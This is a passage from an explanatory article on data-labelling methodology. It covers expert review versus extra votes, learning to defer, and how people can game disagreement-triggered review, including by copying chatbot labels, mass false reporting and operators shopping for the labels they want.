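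Extra votes can also be worse than relying on one good rater. If three raters are right 60%, 70% and 80% of the time, their majority is right 78.8% of the time, so the best rater would do better alone.

Sheng and colleagues then asked which examples should get the extra votes. Choosing those with the most divided votes, the obvious approach, eventually did worse than giving every example the same number. Votes on a difficult example stay divided however many the builder buys, so the method kept selecting the same few examples and never revisited those on which the first raters had agreed on the wrong label.

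Their alternative estimates the chance that the current majority is wrong. It starts by treating every possible split of opinion as equally likely, then updates on the votes:

| Votes | Entropy of the votes | Estimated chance that the majority is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| 3–0 | 0 | 6% |
| 2–1 | 0.92 | 31% |
| 3–2 | 0.97 | 34% |
| 600–400 | 0.97 | Almost 0% |

Votes of 3–2 and 600–400 are equally contested when measured by entropy, but only the 3–2 result could easily change with more votes. Models averaged 76.4% accuracy when extra votes went to the examples whose results could most easily change, compared with 73.7% when every example got the same number of votes. Choosing examples by both this measure and the uncertainty of a model trained on the data raised the average to 79.5%.

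The simulated raters were all equally accurate, their mistakes were independent, and every example was equally hard. Among real raters, a 600–400 vote may reflect a difference in values rather than mistakes.

### When a cheaper rater will do

Extra votes are not the only alternative to an expert. A project may have a less qualified rater whose labels are usually good enough, such as a medical resident working under a physician. Zhang and Chaudhuri (2015), in *Active Learning from Weak and Strong Labelers*, designed a method that learns where the two differ. It first infers the label if all the plausible classifiers agree. For the remaining examples, a second model, the difference classifier h, predicts whether the resident would contradict the physician:

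if h(x) = +1, ask the physician; if h(x) = −1, ask the resident

The method sends as few examples as possible to the physician while keeping the difference classifier's missed differences below a strict limit. Minimising the classifier's total errors instead would be a mistake, because a false alarm costs only a physician's fee, while a missed difference puts a wrong label into the training data. These wrong labels tend to cluster in the kinds of case the resident repeatedly gets wrong.

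The method saves money if the resident is reliable on a good share of the borderline cases. If the resident and the physician differ on all of them, every borderline case goes to the physician anyway. It also works poorly if the resident's mistakes are random, since there is no pattern to learn.

Yifang Chen (2022), in *Improved Adaptive Algorithm for Scalable Active Learning with Weak Labeler*, objects that this approach makes the strong assumption that a good difference classifier exists. Zhang and Chaudhuri's analysis partly answers this objection, because a classifier that always predicts a difference never misses one. The method can then stay accurate, but it saves nothing. Chen's alternative doesn't need to know the weaker rater's accuracy in advance, and in a test on deliberately corrupted images of digits it used significantly fewer labels than ordinary training did.

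### Learning to defer

A model can also label most examples itself and pass the rest to a person. Older methods, known as rejection learning, charge the model a fixed price γ for passing and let it pass whenever it is too unsure. Madras, Pitassi and Zemel (2017), in *Predict Responsibly*, replaced the fixed price with the person's own expected mistakes and called the result learning to defer. Training minimises

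Σ [(1 − s) × model's loss + s × expert's loss]

where s is 1 if the model defers and 0 if it doesn't, and a loss measures how wrong an answer is. For example, a model may be poor at recognising melanomas without pigment. A rejection rule would send them to a doctor. But if the doctor is even worse at recognising them, the model should decide despite its doubts. Madras and colleagues tested the idea with simulated decision-makers, some of them biased or inconsistent, and found that it could make the whole system more accurate, fairer or both.

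They also proved that the two approaches are equivalent if the expert's loss is the same on every example. Many labelling projects meet this condition because they treat the expert as always right, so they have no way to learn which cases the expert handles badly.

Mozannar and Sontag (2020), in *Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert*, worked out the best possible rule:

defer if P(expert is right | x) ≥ the model's highest P(label | x)

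A model should defer to an expert only if the expert's chance of being right exceeds the model's by at least c, the cost of consulting the expert divided by the cost of a wrong label. If a wrong label costs $10 and an expert's opinion costs $1, then c = 0.1. A model that is 85% sure should then defer to an expert who is right 97% of the time on such cases, a difference of 0.12, but a model that is 60% sure should not defer to one who is right 65% of the time, a difference of only 0.05. A split vote shows that the raters are unsure, but applying this rule also requires an estimate of how often the expert is right on such cases.

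To train such a system, Mozannar and Sontag add "defer" to the list of possible labels. The model divides 100% among them, and the loss for each example is

−log P(correct label) − [1 if the expert was right, otherwise 0] × log P(defer)

If the best label has a 60% chance of being right and the expert has a 90% chance, the ideal model assigns 0.6 ÷ 1.9 = 32% to the label and 0.9 ÷ 1.9 = 47% to the expert, so it defers to the expert. One network learns both to label and to defer, which lets a small model concentrate on the cases the expert finds difficult.

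In *Realizable H-Consistent and Bayes-Consistent Loss Functions for Learning to Defer* (2024), the expert's cost takes a more flexible form:

α × [1 if the expert is wrong, otherwise 0] + β

where β is the fee and α is the weight given to a mistake. All these rules need a record of how often the expert is right on different kinds of case, and the record goes out of date when the experts change. *Online Learning-to-Defer with Varying Experts* (2026) takes up that problem.

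### Two tests with language models

Wayfair's photo-checking router applies a similar rule to language models and sends photos to people only as a last resort. Lyu and colleagues calculated that always choosing the better of the model's direct and reasoning versions would have given only 79.1% accuracy, compared with 82.8% when the router could also send photos to people.

Its choice of photos was far from perfect. Of the 305 photos sent to people, both versions had failed on about 155 (51%), and at least one version already had the right answer on the rest. Across the whole test, both versions failed on about 294 photos, and people never saw nearly half of those. Both versions ran on Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, a small model from 2025, so people would probably have less to do with a current model.

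The router also learned from 6,550 photos that people had already labelled. Wayfair needed those labels before launch anyway, but another project might have to buy them. Routing by the models' stated confidence was about as accurate, and it needs labels only to set its thresholds.

A cascade of reviewers can save the scarcest person's time, as it did in Yi's transcription project. On the test page of 380 fields, one reviewer corrected 70 and another 100, but the final reviewer corrected only 16. The two reviewers' versions had word error rates of 3.0% and 0.8%, and the final version had 0.3%. Running everything twice therefore lowered the error rate by about half a percentage point compared with the better version. That may be worth paying for in a test set, where mistakes distort every later comparison, but less so in a large training set.

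### What an expert is worth in votes

When three raters who are each right 80% of the time split two to one, the majority label is also right 80% of the time, the same as a single vote. Buying two more votes raises accuracy to 89.6%, which is what a majority of three such raters achieves on average. An expert who is right 95% of the time raises it to 95%.

The votes add 9.6 percentage points for the price of two, or 4.8 points each. The expert adds 15 points. The expert is therefore the cheaper way to correct a label only if an opinion costs less than 15 ÷ 4.8 = 3.1 votes. In general,

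break-even price in votes = n × (e − q₀) ÷ (qₙ − q₀)

where q₀ is the current accuracy, qₙ is the accuracy after n more votes, and e is the expert's accuracy on these examples.

Buying the votes one at a time costs less. If the fourth vote agrees with the majority, the count is 3–1 and a fifth can't change the result. This happens 68% of the time, so the average purchase is 1.32 votes instead of two, and the break-even price falls to 2.1.

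If a builder needs every label to be about 95% accurate, the expert replaces between four and six additional votes, because four more votes raise accuracy to 94.2% and six raise it to 96.7%. The lower break-even prices apply when money is short and the builder wants to correct as many labels as possible across the dataset.

The result changes completely on examples that raters find harder:

| Raters' accuracy | After two more votes | Break-even price, expert right 95% of the time | Break-even price, expert right 85% of the time |
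|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 89.6% | 3.1 votes | 1.0 vote |
| 70% | 78.4% | 6.0 votes | 3.6 votes |
| 60% | 64.8% | 14.6 votes | 10.4 votes |
| 50% | 50% | No limit | No limit |

If raters choosing between two labels are right only 50% of the time, they are guessing, and more votes won't help. An expert who is right 95% of the time raises accuracy by 45 percentage points, so expert review makes sense if that gain is worth the fee. Paying an expert who is also guessing doesn't improve accuracy.

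You can't tell from a split vote which row of the table applies. Suppose raters are right 80% of the time on four fifths of a dataset and guess on the rest. They split on 75% of the examples they guess on and 48% of the others, so 28% of the splits come from guesswork. The majority is then right in 72% of splits, and two more votes raise that to only 78%. The break-even price for the better expert rises from 3.1 votes to 6.8.

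### Delay, scarce experts and reusable rulings

When comparing expert review with extra votes, a builder should count the cost of waiting as well as the expert's fee. Crowd workers or AI models may supply extra votes within minutes, while a specialist may take a week. If a project labels 1,000 examples a day and an unclear rule affects 2% of them, a week's wait adds 140 examples that someone may have to relabel. Pausing labelling avoids this but delays everything else.

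Some experts can't provide more time however much they are paid. Giving them one case then means losing the benefit they would have provided on another. Suppose a specialist can judge 100 split votes, and the alternative is to collect two more votes on each. The specialist would correct about five more labels than the extra votes would if raters are right 80% of the time on those examples, and 45 more if raters are guessing.

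Extra votes can help find the examples that most need the specialist. In the mixed dataset above, guesswork accounts for 28% of two-to-one splits but 38% of those still split three to two after five votes. A "cannot be labelled" button or a model that predicts disagreement could add to this modest improvement.

A ruling can also settle the labels of similar examples. If its reasoning settles m of them as reliably as the original, the break-even price rises from 3.1 votes to 3.1 × (1 + m). An expert who costs as much as 30 votes would be too expensive for a single example but worth paying if each ruling also settled nine others. In the tutoring project, 120 explained decisions led to corrections to hundreds of other labels.

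Reusing a ruling also spreads any mistake in it to every example it settles. Paying a second expert to check a ruling is expensive for one example, but if the ruling will settle 100 examples, the check adds only a hundredth of the expert's fee to the cost of each.

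## How the trigger can be gamed

All these calculations assume that raters vote honestly. But when disagreement triggers a review, some people gain by creating disagreement and others by hiding it.

| Who | What they might do | What they gain | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paid raters | Give the label they expect from others | Less work, safer pay | Laboratory experiments |
| Paid raters | Copy labels from an AI model | Faster work | Observed in a writing task, simulated for labels |
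| A hostile minority | Disagree on purpose | Delay, or a blocked decision | Mostly simulations |
| Users | File false reports or baseless complaints in bulk | An opponent's post removed, or another chance for their own | Observed on large platforms |
| Operators | Choose the threshold, the reviewer or the cases to reopen | The label they want | Mostly a possibility |

### Agreeing to avoid trouble

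A rater who knows that a split vote means an hour of discussion may choose the label they expect the others to choose. Raters may also do this to protect their pay, since some managers have refused to pay annotators whose labels disagreed.

Paying a bonus for agreement makes this worse. Suppose 90% of comments are harmless, and three raters earn a bonus whenever all three agree. If each is right 90% of the time, they earn it on 73% of comments, but if they call everything harmless, they earn it on every comment. *Mechanisms for Making Crowds Truthful* (2014) found the same weakness in the cheapest payment scheme that gives raters a reason to be honest. That scheme pays raters only when they all agree, and they can earn more by always giving one fixed answer.

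Software that estimates raters' accuracy from their agreement would give such a group the highest scores. *Inference Aided Reinforcement Learning for Incentive Mechanism Design in Crowdsourcing* (2018) proposes a safeguard that cuts the agreement-based part of the pay to zero when the estimates look suspiciously high. A batch in which nearly every comment really is harmless might also activate this safeguard.

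*Putting Peer Prediction Under the Micro(economic)scope and Making Truth-telling Focal* (2016) cites a laboratory experiment in which participants told the truth less often when their pay depended on other people's reports than when it was fixed. They only had to report a signal they had received, and the experimenters told them the payoffs without explaining that honesty could pay. So the experiment doesn't show how often paid labellers conform, which is hard to measure because an insincere label looks the same as a sincere one.

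One defence is to give raters the same amount of work whether or not they agree, as Schaekermann and colleagues did with filler tasks. They also hid each member's revised label until everyone had chosen, to discourage strategic voting. Filler tasks mean paying for labels that nobody needs, and the researchers didn't use theirs. A project could waste less by having raters use that time to recheck other people's unanimous labels.

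Equal workloads don't help if pay still depends on agreement. A flat fee removes the pressure to agree, but then a careless rater earns as much as a careful one.

### Copying the same model

Raters can also agree because they have asked the same chatbot. For *Artificial Artificial Artificial Intelligence* (2023), Veselovsky, Horta Ribeiro and West had workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk summarise research abstracts. They estimated from keystrokes and the style of the summaries that 33–46% of workers had used a language model. They were unsure whether this would hold for tasks less suited to language models. Labelling also leaves less evidence of chatbot use, because clicking a label produces no text to analyse.

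If 40% of raters copied their labels from one model, at least two of the three labels would come from that model on 35% of items. On 6.4% of items, all three would, so a split would be impossible. The copied labels might be accurate, but the builder would be paying three raters for a single opinion that it could get for much less by querying the model directly.

### Scoring raters without the right answers

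Peer prediction is a family of methods that score raters against one another in ways meant to reward honesty. The best-known is the Bayesian truth serum, which Drazen Prelec proposed in 2004. Each person gives an answer and also predicts how many others will give each answer. The score for the answer is

ln(share who gave the answer ÷ share that people predicted)

Suppose 30% of raters call a comment toxic, but the typical rater predicted that 20% would. "Toxic" then scores ln(0.30 ÷ 0.20) = 0.41, and "not toxic" scores ln(0.70 ÷ 0.80) = −0.13. The minority's answer scores higher because it was more common than raters predicted. A second score rewards accurate predictions.

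The method rewards honest answers because people treat their own opinion as evidence about everyone else's. Someone who finds the comment toxic will usually expect more people to agree than others would predict, and so will expect "toxic" to be surprisingly common. However, each rater has to make a prediction as well as choose a label, and the method needs many raters per item, so it is a poor fit for a project with three raters.

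Other methods need fewer raters because they compare answers across many items. *Securely Trading Unverifiable Information without Trust* (2019) describes one for hospitals that label medical images whose true diagnosis is unknown. It rewards two hospitals for agreeing on the same image and subtracts their agreement on different images. Hospitals that always give one answer agree as often on different images as on the same image, so they score zero.

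This doesn't stop raters who copy the same model, because the model's answers vary from item to item. Zhang, Pang and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating LLM-corrupted Crowdsourcing Data Without Ground Truth*, therefore have the builder label the items with a model too, and compare only items that received the same AI label. The table shows the effect when half of all comments are toxic, and honest raters and the model are each right 80% of the time, with independent errors:

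| Two raters | Agree on the same comment | Agree on different comments | Score | Score among comments with the same AI label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Label honestly | 68% | 50% | 18 | 12 |
| Call everything safe | 100% | 100% | 0 | 0 |
| Copy the same model | 100% | 50% | 50 | 0 |

Under the simpler score, copying pays almost three times as well as honest work. Under the adjusted score it pays nothing.

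Zhang and colleagues tested the adjusted score on two real datasets, replacing some of the raters with simulated cheats. Some cheats copied GPT-4, some answered at random and some usually gave the most common label. On 10,461 comparisons of chatbot answers, the score distinguished cheats from the original raters with an average AUC of 0.85, compared with 0.65 to 0.70 for four other methods, including Dawid–Skene. On labels for hateful comments, the best of the other methods was almost as good (0.84 compared with 0.85).

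The method works best when the builder picks the same model the cheats used. Labelling half of the items with that model was usually enough to beat the simpler score, so the builder may not have to label them all. The method is less reliable against someone who forms an honest opinion and then blends it with the model's answer, and catching that may require checking many labels against known answers. Some of the original raters also scored below the average cheat, so a low score is a better reason to inspect someone's work than to withhold their pay.

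Raters who coordinate can still defeat these methods. *Equilibrium Selection in Information Elicitation without Verification via Information Monotonicity* (2016) proves that, for a large class of them, raters can't earn more by being honest than by following certain schemes in which everyone swaps the labels, such as writing "toxic" for "safe". A few items with known answers would expose a complete swap.

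### Auditing labels that nobody disputed

The direct remedy for false agreement is to also send a random sample of unanimous items to review. This works even when the false agreement isn't strategic. For example, Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk suggest, as a hypothesis to test, that stressful working conditions could bias many raters in the same direction.

Suppose a dataset has 10,000 items, of which 1,000 are contested. Auditing 5% of the other 9,000 adds 450 reviews, so the reviewers' workload rises by 45%. If 2% of the unanimous labels are wrong, the audit will find about nine of the 180 errors. That is a lot of reviewing to correct nine labels, but it also gives an estimate of the error rate, roughly 1–4%, and may reveal that the same few raters made most of the mistakes.

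A random audit is weaker against a small, targeted attack. If colluding raters mislabel only ten items, auditing 5% has a 40% chance of including at least one of them. Auditing raters with suspicious scores more heavily would improve those odds, as long as some of the audit stays random. Reviewers shouldn't know which items are audits, or they may approve the unanimous ones without much thought.

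When software decides what to escalate, someone who can alter an input might make a case look easy so that it escapes review, or make many cases look hard so that they use up the review budget. Random audits that ignore the usual trigger can catch some of the cases made to look easy. Spending limits can limit how much of the budget the others use, though they may also delay genuine cases.

### Flooding the queue

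A single dissenting vote can trigger a review, which gives a hostile minority a lot of power. Suppose three raters label each item and honest raters split on 10% of items. Now 5% of raters start to dissent every time. They can't see the other votes, but on most items they can guess the obvious label and give a different one. An item avoids review only if all three of its raters are honest and agree:

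share reviewed = 1 − 0.95³ × 0.90 = 22.8%

The queue grows from 10% of items to about 23%, and sabotage accounts for 56% of it. If reviewers can handle only 10% of items and choose cases at random, they will review 44% of the queue, leaving most of the genuine disputes waiting. Adding raters makes the problem worse. With five raters per item, the queue would reach 30% of items even if honest raters still split on only 10%.

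Statistics on each rater would quickly expose such a crude attack, because the saboteurs are involved in a split on essentially every item and honest raters on about 19%. A saboteur who dissents only on a chosen 2% of items is much harder to spot. Over 100 items, this saboteur is outvoted about five times and an honest rater in an honest panel about three times, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

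These statistics can also penalise honest raters who often disagree with the majority. Removing those raters would make the labels more uniform but possibly less accurate. A reviewer can read a sample of a frequent dissenter's reasons before acting, which helps but takes time.

The statistics themselves fail if there are enough saboteurs. Truong, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Community Notes are Vulnerable to Rater Bias and Manipulation*, tested this on Community Notes, the system in which users of the social network X write and rate corrections to posts. It aggregates ratings instead of escalating disputes, but it faces the same problem of deciding whose disagreement to trust. Its open-source software models each rating as

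rating = overall average + rater's leniency + note's helpfulness + (rater's bias × note's bias)

X publishes a note if its estimated helpfulness is high enough and its estimated bias is low enough, so the note needs support from people with different views. A filter removes raters who often contradict the final decisions.

Truong and colleagues ran this software on 1.8 million simulated ratings from 10,750 raters. Some of the raters, acting without coordination, deliberately marked down notes they thought were helpful. The filter caught most of them when they were fewer than about 10% of raters. At around 12%, they shifted the consensus the filter used to judge everyone, and it stopped removing them. After that, every note the system published was unhelpful.

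The result comes from one simulated run for each combination of settings, with saboteurs who consistently attacked helpful notes, so the 12% limit may not hold in general. Truong and colleagues do cite reports of politically motivated down-rating on the real system. Even with only honest raters, more than 40% of helpful notes went unpublished in the large simulations.

Collecting two more votes before calling an expert would resolve many sabotaged splits, since most would end four to one. But it would require up to two extra labels on 23% of items and would outvote some honest raters who were the only ones to notice something.

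### False reports and bulk complaints

Users have flooded review systems with false reports. Meta calls this mass reporting, a coordinated effort to abuse its reporting systems so that it wrongly takes down accounts or content. Gleicher (2021), in *Meta's Adversarial Threat Report*, describes a network in Vietnam that submitted hundreds and sometimes thousands of false complaints against government critics. Many of the complaints came from authentic accounts, so removing fake ones wouldn't have been enough. JURIST's *Meta announces removal of three state-linked fake account networks* (2023) describes a similar campaign in Bolivia, linked to the government and the ruling party.

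These cases show that some people try to game the trigger, but most users may not. *The Social World of Content Abusers in Community Question Answering* (2015) studied Yahoo Answers, where people could file unlimited reports and faced no penalty for false ones. The number of reports each user filed correlated closely with the number that were valid, which suggests that abuse was uncommon. A small organised group could still file false reports without much effect on a correlation across all users.

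The EU's Digital Services Act deals with both kinds of abuse in Article 23. Under the text published by the Council of the European Union, if someone frequently submits "manifestly unfounded" reports or complaints, the platform must warn them and then stop processing their submissions for a reasonable period. It has to judge each case individually and consider at least:

- how many unfounded submissions the person made in a given period;
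- what share of all their submissions these were;
- how serious the misuse and its consequences were;
- what the person intended, if the platform can tell.

The share of baseless reports matters because a civil society group that files 1,000 reports, 50 of them baseless, is very different from a user who files only 50 reports, all baseless. Organisations with "trusted flagger" status, whose reports platforms must handle first, can lose that status if too many of their reports are inaccurate.

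According to Google's *EU DSA Report* for the first half of 2025, the company suspended 67 users for up to six months each for repeatedly filing unfounded legal notices. Google Shopping suspended 40,355 for unfounded complaints. Yet Google Shopping upheld 73% of the complaints it ruled on in that period, so a large volume of complaints can result from many mistakes.

Maynard's *DSA Appeals, By the Numbers* counted 1,654,304 suspensions for unfounded complaints across the largest platforms in the second half of the year, compared with 438 for unfounded notices. YouTube accounted for 92% of the complaint suspensions. Six months earlier, YouTube had reported that it didn't restrict complaints at all, while Google separately listed 114,362 suspended or unprocessed appeals about YouTube advertisements. The platforms had since adopted a standard reporting template, so much of the apparent increase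 may come from a change in how they count suspensions.

A suspension also shows only that the platform considered someone's complaints baseless. The platform made the decisions under dispute and saves money when fewer people complain, so it has a reason to call complaints baseless too readily. Article 23 requires it to publish its criteria with examples, and Article 24 requires it to report the number of suspensions. But organised complainants can use the published criteria to learn how to stay just within them.

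*Victim-Centred Abuse Investigations and Defenses for Social Media Platforms* (2025) proposes charging a fee for reports, which could help pay for checking them, with exemptions for some users, such as minors, who have a clean record. A fee would make thousands of false reports expensive. But it would also discourage some victims from reporting, and a government could afford it more easily than victims could.

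### Choosing the answer in advance

Whoever runs the pipeline can game the trigger without casting a vote, by reopening a case until a reviewer gives the label they want. If 40% of qualified reviewers would give that label, asking one reviewer produces it 40% of the time. Consulting up to three reviewers this way raises the chance to 78%, even if every reviewer is honest.

An operator can also game the threshold for review. The stress test of OpenAI's Model Spec gave very different failure rates depending on how many judges had to object. The researchers reported the rates under both rules, but an operator could publish only the better-looking one. Reviewing only one kind of mistake also biases the results, even without bad intent. Meta's cross-check, for instance, gives some removals a second review but not decisions to leave a post up.

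AI raters make it easier for a researcher to try different set-ups until one gives the result they want. *Large Language Model Hacking* (2025) warns that a researcher's choice of model and settings can undermine the conclusions drawn from AI labels. Trying many set-ups with human raters would be slow and expensive, but a researcher can rerun a model in minutes. If each of 20 set-ups had an independent 5% chance of producing a false finding, there would be a 64% chance that at least one did. Real set-ups share many errors, so the true figure would probably be lower.

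The paper suggests reporting the results from every reasonable set-up instead of just one. This takes more computing, and someone still has to decide which set-ups are reasonable. The paper also found that even 100 human labels limited false findings better than sophisticated statistical corrections to the AI labels.

Blind adjudication makes it harder to steer a particular case. The software assigns reviewers at random and hides who raised the dispute, how the vote went and whether anyone has ruled on it before. The reviewer therefore loses some useful context, such as whether the lone dissenter belongs to the group a joke is about. Passing on the dissenter's argument without their name would preserve some of that context. Money can also influence a reviewer, so the Digital Services Act bars certified dispute bodies from linking their members' pay to the outcome of a case.

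An operator can still discard a blinded reviewer's ruling and ask someone else. To prevent this, the operator has to fix the threshold and the rules for reopening cases in advance, and keep every ruling, including those it later replaces. Publishing the reasons for rulings lets outsiders check whether similar cases received similar treatment. The Digital Services Act requires online platforms to send their reasons for restricting content to a public database, with personal data removed. But writing useful reasons takes reviewers' time, and detailed ones can help people evade the rules. An operator may have a good reason to change a threshold midway, for example if far more cases reach review than the experts can handle. Relabelling a sample under both the old and the new threshold would show how much the change affected the results.
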